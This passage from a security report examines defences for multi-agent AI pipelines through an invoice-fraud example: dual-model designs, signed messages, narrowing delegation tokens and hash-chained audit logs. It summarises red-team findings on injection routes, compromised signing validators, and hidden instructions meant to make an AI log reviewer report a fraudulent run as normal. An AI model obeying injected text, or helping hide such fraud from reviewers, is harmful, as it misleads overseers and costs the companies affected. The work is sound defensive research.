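False content can corrupt an answer without triggering any forbidden action, and this limit is the hardest to remove. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person without violating any policy. They didn't count attacks that only altered text as successful injections. That is reasonable for a test of forbidden actions, but it means their counts of zero successful injections exclude this kind of harm. In the invoice pipeline, a hidden passage could make the reader agent report a genuine bill as a duplicate. The supplier would then go unpaid,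 and there would be no transfer for the software to block.

A stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted, including the text of a message. But an agent under that policy couldn't send anyone a summary of an outside email. Hiding text from the planner can also cause errors. In one AgentDojo task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The payment descriptions were in variables it hadn't opened, so it judged by the amount and changed the password. This didn't violate any policy, because everything the agent had read was trusted.

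### Adoption

SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, published in August 2026, claimed that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The version published by the security firm Sophos names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. When a developer turns it on, it hides untrusted results from the main model by default, which is a version of the Dual LLM pattern. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that tracks labels and enforces policies for selected GitHub tools. This setting is information-flow control, though Microsoft doesn't describe it as a Dual LLM design.

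Google's Chrome and Anthropic's Claude Code use part of the idea by keeping raw outside text away from a checking model. Their main agents still read that text and choose actions in the same context, which CaMeL prevents. So the claim still seems broadly right about the default settings of mainstream products, but developers can now build with these designs.

Microsoft also wants labels to pass between products, so it puts them in the messages of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It plans to propose this to the protocol's developers. A company that receives a labelled item from someone else's server would still need to know who attached the label and whether anyone had changed it since.

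## Proving which agent sent a message and on whose authority

A digital signature lets the receiver check both who attached a label and whether anyone has changed it. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. For a message m, the signer's software uses the private key sk to compute a short code

s = Sign(sk, m)

and the receiver uses the matching public key pk to check that

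Verify(pk, m, s) = true

If someone changes a single character of the message m, the check fails, and it isn't practical to compute a new code that passes without the key sk. In the invoice pipeline, the payment agent could confirm that the summary came unaltered from the reader agent, but not that the account number in it was correct.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a message is new. Someone who copied a signed payment request could send it again a week later, so the request needs an expiry time and a number that the receiver accepts only once. If signing is optional, an attacker could also remove the signature and pass the message off as one that was never signed. A participant raised this problem, for signatures on replies, at a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. An editor of the draft answered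 that it depends on how each company configures its software.

### Credentials that belong to an agent

A signature is useful only if the receiver knows whose key produced it, and an agent's place in the pipeline doesn't establish that. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the IETF by staff of OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, would give each agent exactly one identifier and a credential that ties it to a key. If another program answered the orchestrator's call to the judge, it couldn't sign with the judge's key, so the orchestrator could reject its reply.

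The credentials should expire quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the company's identity system can check what software the agent is running and where. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs often use to reach a service, because anyone who obtains a key can use it and the service can't tell who is using it.

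They also require companies to keep credentials away from the language model, so that an injection can't make the model reveal them. The software around the model then has to sign the messages. This protects the key, but ordinary signing software doesn't check the content of what it signs. If an injection changes what the model writes, the software will sign the altered text too.

### Permissions that can only narrow

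Knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent had permission to make it. A delegation token is a signed statement of what its holder may do on someone else's behalf. When an agent passes on part of its work, it issues a new token to the next agent, and that token can't permit more than the agent's own. *DelegateGuard* (2026) expresses this as a set of conditions on a parent token p and a child token c, including

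operations(c) ⊆ operations(p)

sinks(c) ⊆ sinks(p)

depth(c) < depth(p)

Operations are the actions the token permits, sinks are the places the agent may send things, and depth is how many further hand-offs it allows. Two more conditions apply the same principle to the task's purpose and the data's labels.

Suppose the company's orchestrator gives each supplier's bills to a coordinating agent, which then instructs the payment agent. Authority then passes from the finance manager to the payment agent in three steps.

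| Step | Permitted actions | Permitted payments | Expires after | Further hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager to orchestrator | Read invoices, orders and the supplier file; make payments | Up to €50,000 in total, to accounts in the supplier file | One day | 2 |
| Orchestrator to coordinating agent | Read one order and its invoice; make payments | Up to €18,400, to this supplier's account in the file | One hour | 1 |
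| Coordinating agent to payment agent | Make one payment | €18,400, to the same account | Ten minutes | 0 |

Before releasing the money, ordinary software checks the whole chain. In *AgentCap* (2026), it starts with the last token and works back to the first. At each hand-off, it checks that the signature is valid, that the token stays within its parent's limits, and that nobody has revoked it. It runs these checks even if the chain was found valid earlier. *SentinelAgent* (2026) adds to each token a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if someone substituted a different parent. Its chains must begin with a human user, so the payment can be traced to the finance manager's instruction.

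Suppose the reader agent again supplies the false account number. The coordinating agent can't issue a valid token for that account, because its own token covers only the account in the supplier file. But if the finance manager had authorised payments to any account, all three tokens could be valid and the money would still go to the attacker. The protection comes from a restriction that someone set before the invoice arrived, and the tokens carry it through the chain.

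Narrowing would also have limited the ServiceNow attack, in which an agent handling one ticket recruited another that could read confidential records. If the administrator's request had produced a token valid only for categorising one ticket, the recruited agent could not have used it to open a second ticket. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations that are valid only if several people approve them, which might suit large payments.

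#### What narrowing leaves open

The coordinating agent could issue two payment tokens for the same bill. Each would be within its parent's limits, but together they would allow payments totalling €36,800. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrowing alone can't determine which of two agents may spend a remaining allowance. The company also needs a shared running balance, with each payment deducted before the next one starts.

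Narrowing limits the authority that passes down the chain, but text also travels back up. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security team Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent was malicious and returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without its user noticing. Kolhe, who works on agent security products at Okta, presents this as a reason to narrow the research agent's permissions. But this is another case of the confused deputy, because in the post's step-by-step account the assistant placed the order with its own authority. Restricting the research agent would not have stopped the purchase. The assistant's own token would have had to be limited to reading news.

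Most companies can't simply enable such tokens. They commonly use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of agents acting for one another but doesn't itself compute a narrower permission at each step. Formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let a holder add restrictions without contacting the original issuer, but according to Kolhe, no major identity provider supported them natively in March 2026.

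Newer proposals differ in how they enforce the limits. *InterSAGE* (2026) criticises AIP, a competing design, because every receiver must run a rule engine to check its tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds broad agreement that authority should narrow at each hand-off, but calls this "a shared design intuition" among a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

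### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tested signing along with three other defences on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among agents that retrieve company filings, run calculations, analyse results, check them against regulations and write the output. The attacker controls none of the agents but can plant content that at least one of them will read.

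The test covered 14 attack routes, with 50 attempts on each. The researchers wrote the first versions by hand, varied them with templates and revised those that failed against the agents' system prompts. An attempt succeeded if the target agent acted outside its permitted role.

| Category | Success by route | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through user input | Overriding instructions 22%, impersonating a privileged role 18%, redefining the task 16% | 19% |
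| Indirect, through tool outputs | Documents 48%, replies from outside services 44%, changed data formats 38%, tool descriptions 42% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned responses 36%, overlong responses 28%, imitation of system messages 34%, redirected delegation 26% | 31% |
| Cascading, through the orchestrator | Misrouted work 32%, corrupted combination of results 28%, prevented termination 24% | 28% |

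Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest rate for each route. At baseline, when the agents were protected only by instructions in their system prompts, the average across the 14 routes was 31.2%. Because it combines the highest results, this average may be higher than any single model's. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

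The researchers then added four defences, first separately and then together:

- With message signing, each message carries a signature and a record of which agents contributed to it, and the receiver quarantines unsigned messages.
- With boundary filtering, software checks everything that enters or leaves an agent for unexpected structure, wording that resembles an instruction, and excessive length.
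- With role-limited tools, fixed configuration outside the model gives each agent only the access its role needs. The retrieval agent, for example, can search documents but can't run code.
- With anomaly detection, a monitoring agent looks for messages that depart from the expected workflow, such as one sent to an unusual recipient.

The category rates in the following table come from the paper. The last column is their average, weighted by the number of routes in each category.

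| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Cascading | Average of 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary filtering | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

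By this average, boundary filtering helped most and role-limited tools least. But Paul and Nandy also report that role limits stopped every attempt they observed to gain extra privileges. Both can be true, because an agent can do harm with tools it is supposed to have. In the invoice pipeline, role limits would stop the reader agent from making a transfer, but not the payment agent, whose job is to make transfers.

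The paper gives the combined success rate as 4.2%, but its four category rates average about 3.2%, whether weighted or not. The researchers may have left out two categories, since the direct and indirect rates alone average exactly 4.2% and the description of the remaining attacks mentions only those two types. If this is an error, it makes the defences look slightly worse than the table does.

The four defences together stopped more direct attacks than their individual results would predict if they worked independently. Signing and role limits had no effect on these attacks by themselves. Filtering and anomaly detection, if independent, would together let through 6.2% of direct attacks, but the paper reports that only 3.8% got past all four defences. In the studies of stacked safeguards by Yang and by Alotaibi and Ahmed, combinations usually did worse than this kind of calculation predicts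 because the safeguards' failures overlapped. The difference here is only about four attempts out of 150, so chance could explain it.

The attacks were also fixed. The researchers had revised them to beat the system prompts but had not adapted them to the four defences, which gives the defences an advantage. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better, and cite a review in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

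Running all four defences added about 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem than this delay. The filter's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in a workflow, about 29% of harmless workflows would have at least one false alarm.

### What the signing test must have counted

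According to the paper, signing cut successful attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. But an attacker doesn't need to forge one if an injected agent passes on the attacker's text, because the agent's own software would normally sign that message like any other. For example, the reader agent's summary of the tampered invoice would carry a valid signature.

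For the result to hold, most of the poisoned messages must have arrived without a valid signature. This would happen if the testers inserted them directly into the channel between agents and counted each quarantined message as a stopped attack. Such a test usefully measures protection against an outsider who can write to the channel, but the paper's own attacker can't do that. Receivers might instead have used the record of contributors to reject messages that drew on untrusted content, a form of information-flow control, but the paper describes no such rule.

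The other figures don't fit the explanation either. Paul and Nandy claim that signing prevents poisoned responses, imitated system messages and redirected delegation. They don't claim this for overlong responses, which push the receiver's instructions out of its context. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left overlong responses at 28%, the average for the category would be 7%, not 2.8%. Boundary filtering should reduce attacks between agents, since it limits message length and looks for instructions in every message, yet the table shows no effect on them.

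The reported precision is also impossible under the design the paper describes. Fifty attempts on each of four routes make 200 attempts, so the category average can change only in steps of 0.5 percentage points, which allows 2.5% or 3.0% but not 2.8%. The researchers may have used more attempts or another way of averaging in the later tests, but they don't report either. The 91% reduction is weak evidence that signing stops an injected agent from misleading the next one, because we don't know which messages carried valid signatures.

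### When the attacker can sign

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested signing against an attacker who could produce valid signatures. In the paper's pipeline, a supervisor passes each task to a researcher, a validator and then an executor, which can change a database of email records. The language-model agents ran on a version of Gemma 4. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

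The executor requires a single-use signed token tied to one task. It also consults what Safin and colleagues call a policy oracle, fixed code that separately decides whether the action is allowed. In the main attack, they replaced the validator with a compromised routine that approved everything and held the secret needed to sign tokens.

| Safeguards at the executor | Result for unsafe actions |
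|---|---|
| None | All went ahead |
| Signed token only | Same as with no safeguards |
| Policy oracle only | All stopped |
| Both | All stopped |

The signature made no difference because the attacker could produce a valid one. Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They expect signed tokens to help against attackers who lack the signing key, but they didn't test that. They used HMAC, in which the signer and the checker share one secret key, so any component that can check a token can also create one. Public-key signatures avoid this weakness but wouldn't help if a compromised agent's own software signed the attacker's text.

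The policy oracle was almost guaranteed to succeed because, in the main tests, it used the same labels that the researchers later used to score the results. They also tried a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and it stopped every unsafe action too. But the same group wrote the tasks and the list, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that fixed code can enforce a correct policy even when the validator has failed, but not how often a company would write a correct policy.

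In a second attack, the researcher retrieved a document with a forged approval, similar to the invoice's claim that somebody had already confirmed the new account. The forged approval never led the validator to approve an unsafe task, but with the executor's safeguards on, the validator refused 49.1% of safe tasks, apparently because the approval looked suspicious. Safin and colleagues added another model call to remove claims of prior approval before the validator read the text. Refusals of safe tasks fell to 7.4%, but the validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, which the policy oracle stopped. The forged approvals were conspicuous, and Safin and colleagues warn that the filter may do worse against subtler text.

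### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies began serious work on agent identity in 2026, and most of what they have published is still provisional. In February, the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to connect that action to a person's approval, and how to limit the damage after a successful injection. The project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

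NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on the responses, describes people sharing their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. It recommends giving agents their own short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and points to transaction tokens as one way to reduce authority as it passes along a chain. Kasselman and colleagues explain that such a token can fix the amount of a payment, so that someone who steals the token can't use it to make a larger payment. This would protect the €18,400 figure, but the company would also have to fix the account number in the token.

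In October, NIST followed with ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. Safin and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their experiment. To stop a confused deputy, NIST recommends combining narrow delegation with fixed access rules, because no single measure is enough. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

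Respondents to NIST disagree about whether to extend existing standards or design new ones. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said that the larger group favours extending existing standards. The IETF's work mostly follows that approach. Its working group on the identity of software workloads adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and by September had replaced it with its own document, which is still a draft.

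*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual IETF proposal that the organisation has not endorsed, counts several dozen individual drafts on some part of agent identity or delegation. Xue's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), for example, combines OAuth extensions for recording a user's consent with others for passing authority through several agents. Companies that adopt different drafts may find that their agents can't check each other's tokens.

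Governments' public digital services have a similar gap. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a November assessment by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank. She rated existing infrastructure strong at confirming who approved an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She said the means to confirm that an agent is authorized to take a particular action are still "to be built".

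## Building a record that an auditor can rely on

Signatures and delegation tokens help an auditor only if someone keeps them, along with the messages and verdicts they belong to. The company's first log of the invoice payment had only a time, a component and an event on each line, which was too little to explain why the judge approved the transfer. A fuller entry for the judge might look like this:

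| Field | What the judge's entry holds | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Its own number, the number of the run and the step that called it | Where the verdict belongs |
| Exact input, or its hash and the location of a copy | The summary and the proposed transfer | Whether the judge read the note about a confirmed change |
| Source references | The invoice file | Whether anything besides the invoice supported the new account |
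| Versions | The model that answered, the prompt and the settings | Whether a rerun would use the same judge |
| Verdict | "Approve", with any rule applied | What the judge decided |
| Permission used | The number of the delegation token | Whose authority lay behind the payment |
| Result | The bank's reference for the transfer | Whether the action took place |

A hash saves space, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the company kept the invoice file, it could extract the text again with the same software and compare the hashes. If it kept neither the file nor the text, it could not use the hash to find the hidden passage.

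The log's fields must match the statement the auditor wants to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that such a statement must name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would prove or disprove it, and who writes those records. "Our agents pay only genuine suppliers" is too vague, but "Every transfer in March went to an account that was in the supplier file at the time" could be checked, provided the log contains the account numbers. Zhao points out that an IETF working-group draft lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit records, including the action requested but not details such as its recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still omit the account that received the €18,400. A stricter OWASP requirement, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), includes the action's parameters and the approver's identity.

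An auditor may also want to change one step and rerun the later ones to see whether the outcome changes. For this test, the record should include the random numbers behind each model's choices, as Mahale (2026) shows in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. The paper works through a mathematical chain of four steps, two of which have no influence on the outcome. If the later steps run with fresh randomness, one of these irrelevant steps gets the same measured effect as the decisive step, because rerunning everything after it changes the outcome anyway. With the original random numbers, both irrelevant steps correctly get zero. But the decisive step also gets zero in about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through a later step cancel out, so a zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence. Mahale didn't test a working pipeline, and a company that uses a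 hosted model may be unable to get the random numbers.

### Linking the entries

The entries will usually be spread across several logs, because the company, the judge's provider and the bank each keep their own. OpenTelemetry, the standard that TRAIL's traces follow, links such records through shared identifiers. Each span, or unit of work, has its own identifier, that of the whole trace and that of the parent span that started it. When one component calls another, it passes these identifiers along, and the other component copies them into its own record. Someone with access to all the logs can then collect the spans of one trace and arrange them as a tree.

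In the invoice example, the tree would not connect the proposed transfer to the reader agent's summary, because the orchestrator starts every agent and all their spans therefore have the same parent. OpenTelemetry also lets a span link to other spans, and the company could use these links to record what each step received.

| Span | Parent | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator's run | None | None |
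| 2. Text extracted from the invoice | 1 | None |
| 3. Reader agent's summary | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Proposed transfer | 1 | 3 |
| 5. Judge's verdict | 1 | 3 and 4 |
| 6. Release of the money | 1 | 4 and 5 |

The parents and links turn the separate logs into a graph. An auditor who follows the links back from the release of the money finds that every route leads to the invoice and never to the supplier file. The graph can also show the auditor that a record is missing, for instance when the verdict links to span 3 but no log contains a span 3. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) recommends identifiers that point to related records even when those records are unavailable.

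A link shows that a step received an item, but not that the item affected what the step did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a June survey of 71 works, distinguishes connections by how they got into the record. Software can log directly that a step used a document, but a person or a model has to infer later whether the step would have gone differently without it. An agent may also declare a connection itself, for example by citing a source, and the survey treats this as the weakest kind. The reader agent's note that somebody had confirmed the new account would be of this kind, and marking it as the agent's own claim would warn an auditor not to take it as a fact.

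### Chaining the entries

Links are useful only if nobody has changed the entries since. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which the code stored with each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a fixed-length code. The same input always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find another input that gives that code. The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0).

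Suppose the log has three entries, and the vendor of the reader agent later alters entry 2 to hide that its agent supplied the false account. The codes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Original entry | Stored h(i) | Entry after the change | Recomputed h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text extracted from the invoice | 5e1 | Unchanged | 5e1 |
| 2 | Summary: €18,400 to a new account, change confirmed | b07 | Summary: €18,400 to the account on file | 93c |
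| 3 | Proposed transfer: €18,400 to the new account | 2fa | Unchanged | d48 |

An auditor recomputes the codes in order. The code for entry 1 matches, but the codes for entries 2 and 3 don't. Entry 3 fails even though nobody touched it, because h(3) depends on h(2). If the vendor also replaces b07 with 93c, entry 2 passes but entry 3 still fails. For every entry to pass, the vendor has to replace the code of each later entry as well.

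### Rewritten logs and missing entries

Anyone who can write to the whole log can easily replace all the later codes, because the hash function is public and needs no secret key. The new chain would be consistent. To detect such a change, the company can regularly give the latest code to an outside party, which is called anchoring. If the outside party recorded 2fa and the chain now ends in d48, the mismatch reveals the change. The outside party receives only the code, so the company doesn't have to disclose the invoice.

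*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists timestamping services, transparency logs and blockchains as possible anchors. It also warns that outsiders still have to trust a company that runs its own log, even if the log is designed to accept only additions.

Entries written since the last anchor remain unprotected. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests that a high-risk system might anchor its log after every privileged action. The invoice pipeline took 14 seconds to open the file and release the money, so with hourly anchors, someone could have rewritten all the run's log entries before the next anchor. The company could instead require an anchor before each payment.

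Anchoring also reveals when someone has cut off the end of a log. Removing the last entry leaves a valid chain because no later code depends on it. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one random record from a synthetic log. The bare chain detected 88.2% of the deletions, and adding a signed statement of the latest code raised this to 100%. The 88.2% figure is a poor measure of real protection because it depends on the length of the logs. The bare chain misses only the deletion of the last record, so a miss rate of 11.8% implies logs of about eight or nine records. In a log of a million entries, it would detect almost every random deletion, but someone hiding a recent payment would cut off the end of the log rather than delete at random.

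Neither a chain nor an anchor helps with an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system with hash chains and blockchain anchoring, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all. If the payment agent could reach the bank without going through the recorder, the company would have a valid chain that was missing a payment.

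The company therefore needs a record from a component that the agent can't bypass, such as a gateway that every transfer must pass through. Ordinary software would write the gateway's log, and the agents would have no access to it. The company could then check that every transfer in the gateway's log also appears in the pipeline's log, and vice versa.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. The results differ for three emails:

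- All three logs agree on one email, including its recipient, its attachment and a person's prior approval.
- Another email has a confirmation from the chat window in the agent's log, but the permission server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim.
- A further email can't be settled, because the agent's entry lacks an identifier and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour.

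The confirmation in the chat window would have looked convincing without the permission server's log. Even with three logs, an action that avoids all of them goes unrecorded. In the invoice case, a payment gateway would not record the messages between agents, so the company would also need a similar recorder on the channel that carries them.

### False entries in an intact log

A chain also protects statements that were false when they were recorded, such as the reader agent's report that a change of account had been confirmed. An anchor proves only that the entry existed by a certain time. Wang and colleagues also treat correctness as a separate property from protection against later changes. Chaining the transcripts that agents falsified during the Hugging Face breach would have preserved the false commands.

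To expose such a statement, an auditor also needs the extracted invoice text and the account number from the supplier file, both logged by software that doesn't depend on the reader agent.

### Three proposals compared

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, want organisations to be able to reconstruct how a particular model came to be in use. Small pieces of code attached to existing software record events such as training, testing and deployment in a hash-chained log. People add their decisions, such as approving a model or waiving a safeguard, and their reasons to the same log.

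Tallam's design focuses on actions. A central policy engine decides whether an agent may act, and four groups of existing controls (for networks, identities, devices and data) carry out the decision. The engine signs a record of the full chain of delegation, the decision and the policy clauses behind it. Each group of controls adds a signed report on whether it carried out its part of the decision.

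*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reviews 180 studies of trust, risk and security. It recommends immutable logs of every decision and every message between agents, with a separate trail for each role.

| Proposal | What it records | Who writes it | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | A model's history, people's approvals, and basic data about live requests | Code attached to existing software, and people | They built a working library but measured nothing |
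| Tallam | Authority, decision, policy clauses and enforcement for each action | The policy engine and the controls that carry out its decisions | Synthetic records and simulated agents |
| Raza and colleagues | Decisions and messages between agents | Not fixed, as the review proposes no architecture | Nothing |

Ojewale and colleagues' log would record which version of the judge was running and who had approved it. It would probably not contain the hidden passage, because for live requests their library stores hashes and, at most, a short preview. The log's core fields also don't include a parent step, although a company could add one. They write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but Tallam's deletion test contradicts the claim about truncation unless someone outside holds the latest code.

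Tallam's record would trace the payment to the finance manager's authority and to the clause that allowed it. But it has no field for the text that the agents read, so the company would still have to store the invoice text and the summary separately. The engine can also record only the points where the agent software lets it step in, although Tallam describes the records as "complete by construction". All such software lets it step in just before an action, but little of it does when the agent forms a plan.

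The most distinctive part of Tallam's design is that an auditor who has only some of the records should still be able to set an outer limit on what the agents did. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, this limit never excluded an action that had taken place, and it never became looser as more records arrived. Even so, the limit could be too wide to help. If the reader agent's record is missing, for example, the auditor may learn only that the agent did something within its permissions.

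Of the three, Raza and colleagues' recommendation comes closest to what the invoice requires because it includes the messages between agents, but it doesn't give the company a tested design for recording them.

Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in the wider literature. Few systems keep detailed records and use them for several purposes, such as finding faults, blocking unsafe actions and supporting audits. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests a complete chain from evidence to action and recovery. Descriptions of existing systems also rarely mention protecting records against later changes.

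Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure whether a trace is complete, because the missing part leaves no record. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents under a reference recorder that captures everything, then scoring other recorders against it. Their survey isn't exhaustive, since they started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, and 17 of the 71 works they included are preprints without peer review. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which appeared in September, protects its records against changes, so at least the gap in tamper protection may be narrowing.

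### Storage and personal data

A simple pipeline needs little storage for its log. If each of 1,000 invoices a month produced six entries of 20 kilobytes, the log would grow by 120 megabytes a month. Larger systems can produce millions of records, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, and searching them is then harder than storing them.

Personal data is a more serious problem. Invoices can contain names, addresses and bank details, and other pipelines handle medical or employment records. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to prefer metadata to raw text and to redact what they store. But a log reduced to supplier, amount and account would omit the hidden passage that explains the theft. Wang and colleagues similarly note that removing sensitive material may also remove what an auditor needs to check.

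As a compromise, the company can keep the text in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text after a set period without breaking the chain, though it also loses the evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts contents by default and lets the record's keeper disclose individual events. A hash alone doesn't make short data such as account numbers anonymous, because someone could hash every likely number until one matched. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this.

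Deleting whole entries is harder. Tallam explains that the company must either keep enough of the old codes to verify the remaining entries or accept that nobody can check log entries from before a certain date.

### When a language model reads the log

Because people can't read millions of records, Ojewale and colleagues call for tools that summarise them and pick out anomalies. METR and Redwood used language models in this way to investigate the Hugging Face breach. But the log preserves the attacker's exact words, which could include another instruction meant for any model that later reviews the payment. That model might then describe the run as normal. None of the three proposals includes a test of this attack, so it is unclear how often it would work.

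The company can reduce the risk by having ordinary code run the first checks. It can verify the chain, match the log against the gateway and list every payment to an account outside the supplier file, and no wording in an invoice can change the result. These checks would be enough to find the €18,400 transfer.

For questions that need a language model, the company can use the map-reduce pattern, giving each run to a separate model so that a hostile entry in one run can't affect the review of another. The reviewing models should have no tools that can change the log or close a case. People should also check a sample of the runs the models have cleared, because a successful injection would most likely stop a model from raising a warning.

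### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require some record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 also requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively.

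The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of its Omnibus reforms, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. *Agentic process evidence* and Zhao both give the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and access to education
- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I

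Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale points out that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logs that could support an explanation do not become compulsory until 16 months later.

The invoice pipeline would probably not be covered. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, agents may count as high-risk in areas such as healthcare, employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Paying suppliers doesn't clearly belong to any of these. A pipeline with the same structure could well be covered if it screened job applicants, with one agent summarising each application, another ranking the candidates and a judge checking the ranking.

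It is uncertain whether Article 12 would capture that pipeline's whole decision chain. The Act specifies no log format for agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the design open. A log with the time of each summary, ranking and verdict would record events automatically, but it wouldn't show an auditor that the summary had left out a candidate's main qualification. The evidence would also be split across several agents' logs, as Solozobov notes, and Article 12 doesn't specify how to join them.

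A stricter reading is possible, because the purpose of the logs is to make the system traceable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that agents' audit trails must reconstruct an extended chain of decisions and actions. The duty of oversight also supports the stricter reading. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log might satisfy part of Article 12 but contain too little to show that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

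Chinese guidance is also fairly general. The Singapore Consensus cites a national framework under which operators of large models should log system and user activity, and security recommendations that include a complete log audit mechanism for OpenClaw. In the EU, much will depend on the delayed standards. If they require only timestamps and event names, the provider of the recruitment pipeline could comply without keeping the inputs, links and independent records that an auditor would need.
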